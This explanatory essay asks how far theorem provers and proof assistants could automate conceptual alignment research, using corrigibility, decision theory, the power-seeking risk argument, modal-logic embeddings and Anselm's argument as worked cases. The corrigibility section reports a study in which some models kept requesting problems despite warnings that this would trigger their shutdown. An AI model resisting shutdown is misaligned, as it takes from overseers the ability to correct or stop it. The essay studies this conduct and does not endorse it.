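# How Much Conceptual Alignment Research Could Automated Reasoners Do?

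## Conceptual alignment research and the tools that might do it

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train a model, measure how often it deceives or flatters, change the training and measure again. Another part, which people in the field call conceptual alignment research, relies on argument. Researchers try to work out what it would mean for a system to be safe or well-intentioned, which reasons for expecting danger are sound, and what a rational agent would do in situations that no current system has faced.

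AI systems already do some of the experimental part of alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents worked on ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can score. The results may not carry over to open-ended research, where quality is hard to judge and the stakes are higher. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) fear that AI agents will produce safety research that looks compelling but contains errors nobody catches, and that a developer will rely on it to release a dangerous system. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may differ.

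Formal proof is therefore one possible substitute for the missing experiment. If someone can write an argument about AI in a formal language, a program can check whether the conclusion follows. Since the 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have done this with proofs of God's existence, a whole metaphysical theory and logics of obligation. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2019) call the practice computational philosophy in *Computer Science and Metaphysics*. Its results show what machines contribute to this kind of work and what people still have to do.

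### The term and its definitions

The term goes back to Adam Shimi's post on a researchers' forum, *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), in which he divided the field in two. Applied research tests ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields such as deep learning. Conceptual research clarifies muddled notions such as deception or power-seeking, which is called "deconfusion", and looks for solutions to the problems this reveals. Shimi was classifying pieces of research, not researchers, and he did not equate conceptual research with turning philosophy into mathematics.

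Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* draws the line differently, by how people evaluate the work. In some domains they watch a number, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, which includes mathematics, they rely on experiments, formal methods, or both. In conceptual research none of these checks is available, and people can only think and argue, as in philosophy, forecasting the distant future and some political debate. The definition does not depend on the skills the work takes, so Einstein's relativity, though a conceptual breakthrough, does not count, because physicists could check it by prediction and calculation. A hypothesis about deceptive AI does count if people have to rely on it before they can test it, even if a test becomes possible later.

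In a later essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith treats philosophy as a narrower domain within conceptual research. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition for their tests of language models in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. They define conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions with little empirical evidence and no answer that anyone can verify in practice.

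Carlsmith defines research as conceptual when two kinds of checks are unavailable, one of which is formal methods. Anything a theorem prover can settle is therefore not conceptual, so provers can do no conceptual research by definition. The useful question is how much of the work that people now judge by argument alone could become formally checkable.

Some of Carlsmith's own examples seem to fall on both sides of this distinction. They include attempts to formalize the notion of an agent, and a formal treatment of reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A program can check the theorems in such a paper, but no proof from the paper's definitions can settle whether they capture what people mean by an agent. From here on, "conceptual alignment research" therefore has a wider sense and means work on making AI safe that proceeds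 mainly by argument and analysis and is hard to check by experiment, whether or not formal methods could check parts of it.

### Three examples

A corrigible system lets people correct it or shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out how more detailed definitions differ. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) require that the system tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive them, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Elliott Thornley requires less. His agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to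 switch it off.

Experiments can only partly resolve a disagreement like this. In a 2026 study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept answering problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When a team at DeepMind told three models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. Whether the original behaviour showed a lack of corrigibility or only reflected an unclear instruction depends on what corrigibility requires, which the data don't determine.

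Decision theory, the study of rational choice, is a more mathematical example. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent and her perfect psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and must each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

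An agent who follows causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects, and her act has no effect on her twin. Let *p* be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth *p* × 1,000,000 dollars on average, and defecting is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever *p* is. So she defects, her twin does too, and each leaves with 1,000 dollars. An agent who follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, asks which output of her decision procedure would be best, given that her twin runs the same procedure. She and her twin therefore both cooperate, and each leaves with a million dollars.

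Both calculations are correct, but the parties disagree about which one answers the question. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) grants that many decision theorists consider defection against a perfect copy rational, but argues that a programmer writing the algorithm for an agent that will meet its copy should not choose causal decision theory. Cooperators can also do better on average when the copy is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time, whichever it chooses, then with the payoffs above cooperators average 900,000 dollars and defectors 101,000.

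Cooper and colleagues separate the two kinds of question in their test of how well language models reason about such cases. The test has 407 multiple-choice questions that measure ability, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of them correctly in August 2026. Another 130 questions measure a model's attitudes to the rival theories and do not count toward the score.

The last example is an argument that capable AI systems will seek power. Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives it six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

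1. Building powerful AI systems that act as agents will become possible and affordable.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow into the disempowerment of all humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

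Carlsmith attached rough probabilities to the premises and arrived at about 5% for the whole.

The usual support for premises 3 and 4 is "instrumental convergence", the idea that power helps with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument needs an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

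### Six tasks

All three examples mix several kinds of work, and a machine might be good at one and useless at another, so it helps to separate six tasks.

| Task | What it involves | An instance |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing concepts | Deciding which notion deserves study | Does corrigibility include honesty toward programmers, or only shutdown? |
| Stating the claim formally | Writing it in a language with fixed rules | Which formula expresses "a wide range of agents are likely to pursue power"? |
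| Deriving consequences | Finding out what follows from the assumptions | What does a given decision theory recommend to an agent with a twin? |
| Checking consistency | Finding out whether the assumptions can all hold together | Can any agent meet all of Thornley's conditions? |
| Varying assumptions | Dropping, weakening or replacing some of them | What changes if the twin matches the agent only 90% of the time? |
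| Judging premises and relevance | Deciding whether the assumptions are true and the result matters | Do real AI systems have goals in the sense that the argument needs? |

The order is only rough. People often return to their concepts after finding a contradiction, and a premise that looked harmless in English may look doubtful once someone has written it as a formula. The programs below derive consequences and check consistency directly, and they make it easy to vary assumptions once a person or another program has proposed the variants.

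### Provers, proof assistants and model finders

A stripped-down version of the power-seeking argument is enough to show what each tool does. Call some AI system Alpha.

1. Power would help every capable agent reach its goals.
2. Alpha is a capable agent.
3. Therefore, Alpha seeks power.

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, meaning that no structure makes the premises true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. This one is invalid. Suppose the world contains only Alpha, which is capable and would benefit from power but does not seek it. Both premises are then true and the conclusion is false. Logicians call such a structure a countermodel. It shows that the premises, as written, do not guarantee the conclusion, which is the gap Thorstad found in the full-size argument. A countermodel need not be realistic, and this one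 is not evidence that systems like Alpha will be harmless.

The argument becomes valid with one extra premise, that every agent seeks power if power would help it. Whether the argument is sound depends on this premise, which the bank example puts in doubt, and none of the programs described here can determine whether the premise is true.

An automated theorem prover searches for a proof by itself. Prover9 (2009), a widely used example, accepts a list of statements in which the user has included the *negation* of the conclusion. For the repaired argument the list is:

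```
-capable(x) | helped(x).
capable(alpha).
-helped(x) | seeks(x).
-seeks(alpha).
```

The minus sign means "not" and the bar means "or", so the first line means "if x is capable, power would help x". The program combines lines until it reaches a contradiction. Lines one and two give `helped(alpha)`, which with line three gives `seeks(alpha)`. This contradicts line four, the negated conclusion, so the conclusion follows from the premises. Prover9 works in first-order logic, which can quantify over individuals such as Alpha but not over their properties; higher-order logic (HOL) can do both. When a conclusion does not follow, this kind of search may run forever, which is one reason to have a separate program that looks for countermodels. Prover9 comes with one called Mace4.

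A proof assistant is a program that lets a person build a proof and checks every step. Isabelle/HOL and Lean are the best known. A user could enter the repaired argument in Isabelle and write out the two steps by hand, first that power would help Alpha and then that Alpha seeks it. The kernel, a small trusted core of the program, would accept both steps, but it would reject the second without the extra premise.

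Isabelle users rarely write every step of a proof, because a component called Sledgehammer searches for proofs on their behalf. According to its manual, *Hammering Away* (Blanchette, 2025), Sledgehammer takes the statement the user wants to prove, adds hundreds of facts from the loaded libraries that look relevant, and sends everything to several outside provers at once, with a default limit of 30 seconds. When a prover succeeds, Sledgehammer usually offers a line of Isabelle text that rebuilds the proof through the kernel. The manual's first example is the claim that if the one-item lists [*a*] and [*b*] are equal, then *a* equals *b*. Four provers succeed, and each yields a one-line proof that runs in under a millisecond.

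The rebuilding matters because the translation into the outside provers' languages is not fully reliable. Paulson writes in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* that the tool's output "cannot be trusted, but it does not need to be trusted". Sledgehammer also has two side effects that are useful to philosophers. It trims the facts used in a proof to a minimal set, which can expose a premise the proof doesn't need, and the outside provers sometimes detect that the background assumptions contradict one another.

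A SAT solver handles a much simpler kind of problem. Given a formula built from letters that are each true or false, it decides whether some assignment makes the formula true. Suppose Alpha is the only object in the world, and let *c* stand for "Alpha is capable", *h* for "power would help Alpha" and *s* for "Alpha seeks power". The original premises and the negated conclusion become "not-*c* or *h*", "*c*" and "not-*s*". All three are true when *c* and *h* are true and *s* is false, which is the countermodel from before. The extra premise adds "not-*h* or *s*". Now *c* being true requires *h* to be true, which requires *s* to be true. That contradicts "not-*s*", so none of the eight possible assignments works.

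A model finder automates the step from the argument to such formulas. It fixes a number of objects, translates the question of whether a countermodel of that size exists, and runs a solver on the result. If there is none, it moves on to the next size. The toy argument needs six letters and has 64 assignments with two objects, but needs thirty letters and has about a billion assignments with ten, so a good solver matters. Isabelle's model finder, Nitpick, is built on Kodkod, a SAT-based model finder for first-order logic (Blanchette and Nipkow, *Nitpick*).

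*Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), the Nitpick user's guide, shows Nitpick and Sledgehammer working together. It starts with the claim that if a set has any member, then "the member of the set" belongs to it. The claim holds in worlds of one or two objects, but with three objects Nitpick finds a countermodel. The set has two members, so "the member" picks out nothing in particular, and the logic allows it to denote the third object. Once the user adds the assumption that the set has exactly one member, Nitpick finds no countermodel in any world of up to 50 objects, and Sledgehammer then finds a proof.

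When Nitpick finds no countermodel, the claim still needs a proof, because a countermodel may exist beyond the sizes Nitpick tried. Infinite domains are especially difficult for it. It represents the natural numbers by a finite subset, so it finds no counterexample to the plainly false claim that the operation of adding one has every property.

Model finders can also check whether premises are consistent. Suppose someone adds two more premises to the repaired toy argument: corrigible agents do not seek power, and Alpha is corrigible. The premises now imply that Alpha both seeks power and does not. They also imply every other statement, because no structure makes all five premises true, and so none makes them true while the statement is false. A prover would therefore prove any theorem the user wanted. To check for this problem, an Isabelle user states the lemma "False" and runs Nitpick to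 look for a countermodel. "False" fails in every structure, so any structure that satisfies the axioms is a countermodel, and finding one shows that the axioms are consistent. If Nitpick finds none, that only indicates that something may be wrong, as Blanchette points out. In the toy case, dropping any one of the five premises restores consistency, but logic alone doesn't determine which one to drop.

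### Possible worlds and necessity

Many philosophical arguments depend on claims about what *must* or *could* be the case. Modal logic adds two operators for such claims, □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". The standard account uses a set of possible worlds and an accessibility relation *R*, where *Rwv* means that *v* counts as possible from the standpoint of *w*. Then □*p* is true at *w* if *p* is true at every world accessible from *w*, and ◇*p* is true at *w* if *p* is true at at least one such world. Logics of obligation often use the same definitions, but take the accessible worlds to be those in which everyone does what they ought to do.

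Different conditions on *R* give different logics:

- K sets no condition at all.
- KB makes accessibility symmetric: if *v* is accessible from *w*, then *w* is accessible from *v*.
- S4 makes every world accessible from itself, and makes whatever is accessible in two steps accessible in one.
- S5 combines the conditions of KB and S4, so that the worlds fall into groups within which every world is accessible from every other.

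For S5 one can leave *R* out altogether and read "necessarily" as "in all worlds", as Kirchner and colleagues do.

Whether an argument is valid can depend on the choice of logic. In a small example from Blanchette's guide, Nitpick checks whether a relation that links everything to itself must be symmetric. It finds a counterexample with two objects, *a*₁ and *a*₂, each linked to itself, and a link from *a*₂ to *a*₁ but none back. If the objects are worlds and the links are accessibility, this model meets the conditions of S4. Suppose *p* is true at *a*₁ and false at *a*₂. Then *p* is necessary at *a*₁, because only *a*₁ is accessible from there. Since *a*₁ is accessible from *a*₂, it is possible at *a*₂ that *p* is necessary, even though *p* is false there. The inference from "possibly, *p* is necessary" to "*p*" thus fails in S4 and K, but it is valid in KB and S5. Modal arguments for the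 existence of God commonly rely on this inference, with *p* as the statement that God exists.

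## How an argument is put into a prover

The provers described so far have no symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly", so anyone who wants to check a modal argument by machine has to restate it in a logic without them. Philosophers first did this in first-order logic and later moved to higher-order logic, where the restatement is shorter and closer to the original.

### Worlds and propositions as objects

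In Stanford University's *Computational Metaphysics*, a project that ran parts of a metaphysical theory through Prover9 and Mace4, the researchers turned worlds and propositions into objects, the only things over which first-order logic can quantify. They called the worlds "points", because the theory had its own definition of a possible world. In the Prover9 files that Stanford University published, "necessarily *p*" becomes:

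```
all d (Point(d) -> True(p,d)).
```

This means that *p* is true at every point *d*. "Possibly *p*" becomes the statement that *p* is true at some point. The principle that whatever is necessary is true, which takes four symbols in modal logic (□*p* → *p*), already looks cumbersome in the version that Kirchner and colleagues give, where `W` stands for the actual world:

```
all x (Proposition(x) ->
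  (all y (Point(y) -> True(x,y)) -> True(x,W))).
```

Larger theories need much more of this. Nothing in first-order logic distinguishes a proposition from a point, so the user has to assign them to different sorts. In *Automating Leibniz's Theory of Concepts*, Alama, Oppenheimer and Zalta used four sorts (objects, properties, propositions and points) and added rules to keep them apart. Under one rule, F can hold of X at D only if F is a property, X is an object and D is a point. Predicates also need an extra place for the point. The Stanford researchers could write `World(x)` as long as a proof did not depend on how its truth varied between points. When it did, they had to define a second predicate, `WorldAt(x,d)`, and do the same for five others. Even the existence of a proposition such as "Alexander is king" needs an axiom, because without one the prover cannot derive that an object and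 a property combine into a further object.

Alama and colleagues did the translation by hand. One of their main theorems, applied to Alexander the Great, implies that if Alexander is king but might not have been, then the concept of Alexander contains the concept of being a king, but a counterpart of the concept of Alexander at some other possible world does not. The theorem takes two lines in modal notation and twelve in the first-order version, not counting the definitions of its predicates. Kirchner and colleagues add that the proofs become harder to understand as the encodings grow.

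### The shallow semantic embedding

Higher-order logic (HOL) makes most of this bookkeeping unnecessary, because it has functions and can quantify over them. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson defined the modal operators inside HOL, a technique known as shallow semantic embedding. Benzmüller writes in *Universal Reasoning, Rational Argumentation and Human-Machine Interaction* (2017) that before this technique there was no practical prover for higher-order modal logic, which many arguments in metaphysics require.

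The embedding treats a proposition *p* as a function from worlds to truth values, so *p w* is the truth value of *p* at world *w*. Each logical operator builds new propositions from existing ones. In the definitions below, "λ*w*." means "the function that takes a world *w* and returns what follows", and *R* is the accessibility relation.

| Modal logic | Definition in HOL | What it means at *w* |
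|---|---|---|
| ¬*p* | λ*w*. ¬(*p w*) | *p* is false at *w* |
| *p* → *q* | λ*w*. (*p w* → *q w*) | if *p* is true at *w*, so is *q* |
| □*p* | λ*w*. ∀*v*. (*R w v* → *p v*) | *p* is true at every world accessible from *w* |
| ◇*p* | λ*w*. ∃*v*. (*R w v* ∧ *p v*) | *p* is true at some world accessible from *w* |
| ∀*x*. *P x* | λ*w*. ∀*x*. (*P x w*) | everything has property *P* at *w* |

Finally, a formula is valid if it is true at all worlds: ∀*w*. *p w*. These are all definitions, not axioms, so they cannot introduce a contradiction.

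The inference from "possibly, *p* is necessary" to "*p*" shows how the definitions work together. As a single formula it is ◇□*p* → *p*. To say that it is valid is to say:

```
∀w. (◇□p → p) w
```

The definitions of →, ◇ and □, applied in that order, turn this into:

```
∀w. (◇□p) w → p w
∀w. (∃v. R w v ∧ (□p) v) → p w
∀w. (∃v. R w v ∧ (∀u. R v u → p u)) → p w
```

The last line contains only worlds, a relation between them and a property that worlds may have, with no modal operators. Isabelle does these steps automatically, so the user types only the modal formula.

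The negated formula means that there is a world *a* where *p* is false, and a world *b* accessible from *a* where *p* is necessary. If the user has chosen the logic KB, there is also the assumption that accessibility is symmetric. In the Prover9 notation used earlier, the problem is:

```
-r(x,y) | r(y,x).
r(a,b).
-r(b,x) | p(x).
-p(a).
```

The first two lines imply `r(b,a)`. Together with the third line, this implies `p(a)`, which contradicts the fourth, so the formula is valid in KB. Without the first line there is no contradiction, and a model finder can produce the two-world countermodel described at the end of the previous section.

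Quantifying over properties takes no extra work. A property is a function from individuals to propositions, HOL can quantify over such functions, and the last row of the table applies to them unchanged. HOL also assigns every expression a type, and these types replace the hand-written sorting rules.

The embedding is "shallow" because each modal formula becomes a HOL expression. A deep embedding instead stores formulas as data and separately defines when each one is true. Researchers need deep embeddings to reason about the formulas themselves, for instance about what happens when one variable replaces another.

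### Faithful embeddings

A mistake in the table could change which arguments come out valid. For example, leaving *R* out of the definition of □ gives λ*w*. ∀*v*. *p v*. This is correct for S5 but wrong for K, because Isabelle could then prove □*p* → *p*, which is not valid in K. An embedding is faithful if a formula is valid in the original logic exactly when its translation is valid in HOL.

Researchers originally proved faithfulness on paper. *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (Benzmüller, 2025) proves it in Isabelle for propositional modal logic, which has no quantifiers. The paper defines a deep embedding, which copies the textbook definition of truth at a world, and a shallow one. A function maps each deep formula to its shallow counterpart, and Isabelle proves that the two always agree, first for the simplest formulas and then for those built from them.

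Quantifiers make this harder because a formal language has only as many variables as there are natural numbers, so no assignment of individuals to variables can cover an uncountable domain. *First-Order Modal Logic in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) solves this by proving a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem in Isabelle. The theorem shows that every model contains a countable model that agrees with it on the truth of all formulas, so the countable model can replace the original. The result assumes that the same individuals exist at every world, and the paper leaves the more general case to future work. *Monadic Second-Order Logic in HOL* (2026) applies the method to a logic that also quantifies over sets. *Notes on Gödel’s and Scott’s variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) refers to an earlier proof on paper for the higher-order modal logic in which Kurt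 Gödel's ontological argument is usually stated.

All of these results compare one formal system with another, so no faithfulness theorem establishes whether the modal formula matches what a philosopher meant in English.

### Artifactual theorems and abstraction layers

A faithful embedding can also differ from the theory someone wants to study. Philosophers often state a theory as axioms and rules, whereas the embedding describes models in which those axioms are true. The two match only if the axioms are complete, meaning that everything true in all the models follows from the axioms. Logicians have proved that the axioms of S5 are complete, but they may not know whether those of a new theory are.

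Without completeness, Isabelle may prove statements that follow from how the researchers built the model but not from the theory. Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta (2017), in *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory*, call these artifactual theorems. The table above can already produce some. HOL treats two functions as identical if they always return the same value, so any two properties that necessarily apply to the same things become one property. For example, nothing could be a barber who shaves all and only the people who don't shave themselves, and nothing could be a set of all sets that aren't members of themselves, so the embedding would prove that these two properties are the same. Zalta's theory of abstract objects allows them to differ, since a person can think about barbers without thinking about sets.

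Kirchner and colleagues avoided this result by making the truth of a proposition depend on "states" as well as on worlds. But that did not rule out other artifacts of the model, and in 2019 they still had no completeness result for models of this kind.

Daniel Kirchner's solution was to add an "abstraction layer". Kirchner and colleagues demonstrate it with S5, where it isn't strictly necessary but is easy to follow. They first use the definitions of the embedding to prove the standard axioms of S5, which shows that the axioms hold in the model. They also prove its rules of inference, including modus ponens (*q* follows from *p* and *p* → *q*) and necessitation ("□*p* is true" follows from "*p* is true at all worlds"). From then on, proofs may use only these axioms and rules, without unfolding the definitions. This keeps special features of the model out of the proofs, so whatever the prover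 finds follows from the axioms, even if nobody knows whether the axioms are complete.

People who write proofs by hand often assume *p*, derive *q* and conclude *p* → *q*. Shortcuts like this are usually justified by induction on the structure of formulas, which a shallow embedding does not support, so Kirchner had to derive them from the model too. The guarantee therefore requires some care with the rules, because one that holds in the model but not in the theory could let artifactual theorems back in.

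Restricting the prover in this way can make proofs harder to find. In a small experiment, Benzmüller gave Sledgehammer three axioms of propositional logic and modus ponens, withheld the definitions, and asked for a proof of *p* → *p*. It found one without using the third axiom. For another formula the restricted search failed, but Isabelle proved the formula automatically once it could use the definitions. There is little reason to withhold the definitions for a single argument in a logic known to be complete, but doing so is worth the added difficulty for a whole theory whose axioms are themselves under study. In their work on Zalta's theory, Kirchner and colleagues found that nearly all the pen-and-paper proofs carried over roughly step by step, and some became shorter.

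### Choices before the search

Whoever writes the embedding has to settle several disputed questions before any prover runs. For example, Gödel's manuscript does not fully specify its logic, and Benzmüller and Scott devote a section to the choices this leaves open.

One choice is which modal logic to use. Benzmüller and Scott assume that accessibility satisfies the conditions of S5, but they record which of those conditions each proof uses. Most steps need only K, and the rest need only KB. A reader can therefore see that rejecting S5 does not affect the argument.

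Another is what "everything" covers. Possibilist quantifiers range over all possible individuals, whether or not they exist at the world in question. Actualist quantifiers range only over those that exist there. The definition in the table is possibilist, and the actualist version adds a condition:

```
possibilist:  λw. ∀x. P x w
actualist:    λw. ∀x. (x exists at w → P x w)
```

The difference affects which arguments are valid. For example, the Barcan formula, named after the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus, lets us infer "necessarily, everything is material" from "everything is necessarily material". This inference is valid with possibilist quantifiers, which range over the same individuals at every world, but not with actualist quantifiers, because there might have been an immaterial thing that does not actually exist. Nitpick finds a countermodel with two worlds and one individual. In one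 such model, nothing exists at the first world, so everything there is trivially necessarily material, but the individual exists and is immaterial at a second world accessible from the first.

The choice matters especially for arguments that try to prove something exists. In HOL, the domain of individuals is never empty, so "there is something" is true from the start with possibilist quantifiers but not with actualist ones. Benzmüller and Scott use actualist quantifiers for individuals and possibilist ones for properties and propositions, and they repeat the experiments with other combinations.

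The encoder also decides at which worlds the premises are true. Benzmüller and Scott assert each axiom at all worlds, which is appropriate if the axioms are supposed to be necessary truths. Kirchner and colleagues describe an alternative, which counts a statement as valid if it is true at one designated actual world. If the toy argument's premise "Alpha is a capable agent" holds at all worlds, then Alpha is *necessarily* a capable agent, which few people would accept about a piece of software. That conclusion does not follow if the premise holds only at the actual world.

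Logics of obligation require further choices. *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) studies a logic in which "given *p*, *q* is obligatory" means that *q* is true at all the best worlds where *p* is true. A world can count as best because no other is better, or because it is at least as good as every other. Suppose there are only two *p*-worlds and neither is at least as good as the other. On the first definition both are best, so whatever is true at both is obligatory. On the second there are no best worlds, so every statement counts as true at all of them and is therefore obligatory, including contradictions.

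Some commitments come with HOL itself. For example, every condition that the language can express defines a property. This suits most modal arguments, but Zalta's theory has to restrict which conditions define properties to avoid a paradox, and Kirchner and colleagues had to design their model to preserve that restriction.

### Undecidable in theory, often manageable in practice

No program can determine, for every formula of HOL, whether it is valid. The same is true of first-order logic, but a systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid first-order formula. No such search exists for HOL in its standard interpretation, where "every property" means every function of the right type, because Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no proof system for it can be both sound and complete.

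Provers therefore use a weaker interpretation, introduced by Leon Henkin. Its models may leave out some functions, but they must include every function that an expression of the language denotes. Complete proof systems exist for this interpretation. Every standard model is also a Henkin model, so anything a prover proves also holds in the standard interpretation. However, some formulas that are valid in the standard interpretation have no proof.

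These limits often matter little for small problems. Benzmüller tested 38 valid statements and 5 invalid ones from modal logic on a laptop. With the shallow embedding described above, Sledgehammer proved 36 of the valid statements and Nitpick refuted all 5 invalid ones, usually in less than a second. With a heavier version, in which every formula also carries the set of worlds, the accessibility relation and the assignment of truth values, they proved 34 and refuted 4. With the deep embedding, they proved 33 and refuted 5. Benzmüller cautions that the examples were mostly simple, so the differences are not conclusive.

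Part of the explanation is that unfolded modal formulas are often close to first-order logic, like the four-line problem above. The search becomes much harder when a proof requires a property or proposition that does not appear in the problem. For example, if Löb's axiom from provability logic, □(□*p* → *p*) → □*p*, holds for every proposition *p*, then accessibility must be transitive, but the provers in Benzmüller's experiment could not show this. A person can show it for any world *w* by taking *p* to be "this world is accessible from *w*, and so is every world accessible from it", after which the rest of the proof is routine.

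Provers can sometimes find such a step. The proof of Cantor's theorem, that no function from a set reaches all of its subsets, depends on defining the set of elements that are not in the subsets assigned to them. Benzmüller and Scott report that the higher-order provers Leo-II and Leo-III prove the theorem quickly. But Isabelle could not rebuild the proof with its trusted methods, so a person had to write one that it would accept.

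The search for countermodels is also limited, because Nitpick searches only finite models. Some logics have only infinite models, including one that Benzmüller mentions for reasoning about agents' choices over time. For such a logic, Nitpick can neither refute a false conjecture nor show that a set of axioms is consistent.

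## Finding proofs and superfluous premises: Anselm's argument

When a theorem prover finds a proof, its output shows which premises the proof used. Any premise the proof doesn't use is superfluous, at least in that encoding. But a premise it does use may also be superfluous, because another proof might not use it. To show that the argument needs a premise, someone has to find a countermodel to the argument without that premise.

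Some of the first philosophical results of this kind came from Stanford's computational metaphysics project. In *Steps Toward a Computational Metaphysics*, Fitelson and Zalta (2006) used Prover9 to find proofs of theorems about situations and possible worlds from an earlier paper of Zalta's. According to Kirchner and colleagues, Fitelson and Zalta also discovered a mistake in Pelletier and Zalta's 2000 paper on Plato's Forms. One of the theorems that paper left as an exercise for the reader can't be proved, because it has a countermodel, which Zalta presents in *Towards Leibniz’s Goal of a Computational Metaphysics*.

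Both results were easy to interpret. The project's best-known result, about Anselm's argument for the existence of God, was not.

### Three premises

Anselm (1033–1109), an archbishop of Canterbury, described God as "that than which nothing greater can be conceived". He argued that even someone who denies that God exists understands this phrase, so the being it describes is at least in the understanding. If it were only in the understanding, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same being existing in reality. But we cannot conceive of anything greater than this being, so it must exist in reality too.

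Oppenheimer and Zalta (1991), in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, read this as a step from "there is such a thing" to "it exists". Their quantifier ∃ ranges over everything one can talk about, whether or not it exists in reality, and a separate predicate, E!, means "exists in reality". C*x* means that *x* is conceivable, and G*xy* that *x* is greater than *y*. Let φ(*x*) stand for the condition that *x* is conceivable and nothing greater than *x* is:

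```
φ(x):  Cx ∧ ¬∃y (Gyx ∧ Cy)
```

Finally, let *d* stand for "the one and only *x* such that φ(*x*)". Logicians call such a phrase a definite description. Oppenheimer and Zalta define God as *d*, and they need three premises:

- Premise 1: ∃*x* φ(*x*). There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
- Connectedness: ∀*x*∀*y* (G*xy* ∨ G*yx* ∨ *x* = *y*). Of any two different things, at least one is greater than the other.
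- Premise 2: ¬E!*d* → ∃*y* (G*yd* ∧ C*y*). If *d* does not exist in reality, something greater than *d* is conceivable.

According to Premise 1, at least one thing fits the description. Two different things cannot both fit it, because by connectedness one would be greater than the other. So there is such a thing as *d*, and since *d* fits the description, nothing greater than *d* is conceivable. If *d* did not exist in reality, Premise 2 would imply that something greater is conceivable, which is a contradiction. Therefore *d* exists in reality.

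Connectedness is a surprisingly strong assumption. Blumson (2026), in *Anselm’s God in Isabelle/HOL*, objects that two people may be equally great without being the same person. An argument that didn't need this assumption would be an improvement.

### One premise

Twenty years later, Oppenheimer and Zalta ran the argument through Prover9, which found a proof that used neither Premise 1 nor connectedness, as they reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011). After studying the output, they wrote their own short proof from Premise 2 alone.

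Their proof relies on two facts about definite descriptions in the logic they had used in 1991. One is that a simple statement about "the F", such as "the king of France is bald", is true only if there is exactly one F. A statement is simple, or atomic, if it applies a predicate directly to its subjects, without words such as "not" or "if". The other fact is that if there is such a thing as the F, then it is F. The proof goes as follows:

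1. Suppose that *d* does not exist in reality.
2. By Premise 2, some conceivable thing *h* is greater than *d*.
3. "*h* is greater than *d*" is a simple statement about *d*, so there is such a thing as *d*.
4. Therefore *d* fits its own description, and nothing greater than *d* is conceivable.
5. This contradicts step 2, so *d* exists in reality.

Anyone who accepts Premise 2 has already accepted that something fits the description, though the English sentence hardly suggests this. Suppose nothing fits the description. Then "*d* exists in reality" is false, so Premise 2 is true only if something conceivable is greater than *d*. But nothing can be greater than *d* if there is no such thing as *d*, so Premise 2 is false.

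Blumson's check in Isabelle/HOL revealed another assumption, that "greater than" is an atomic predicate, which step 3 requires. Nitpick at first found a countermodel to the one-premise argument because Blumson had not specified this. After Blumson added it, Sledgehammer found a two-step proof. Even when given all three premises, Sledgehammer suggested a proof from Premise 2 alone. Blumson concludes that the short version has fewer premises about God and greatness, but more, and more controversial, premises about logic. However, no version requires "exists" to be an atomic predicate, though whether existence is a genuine predicate has long been one of the main disputes about the argument.

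Oppenheimer and Zalta also thought the short proof made the structure of the argument clearer. In step 4, the description applies to the very thing it describes. They compared this to "diagonal" arguments such as the proof of Cantor's theorem. Vestrucci (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and in God’s Existence*, replies that this is self-reference but not diagonalization. Cantor takes a complete list and constructs something that differs from every item on it, whereas *d* is not constructed from a list.

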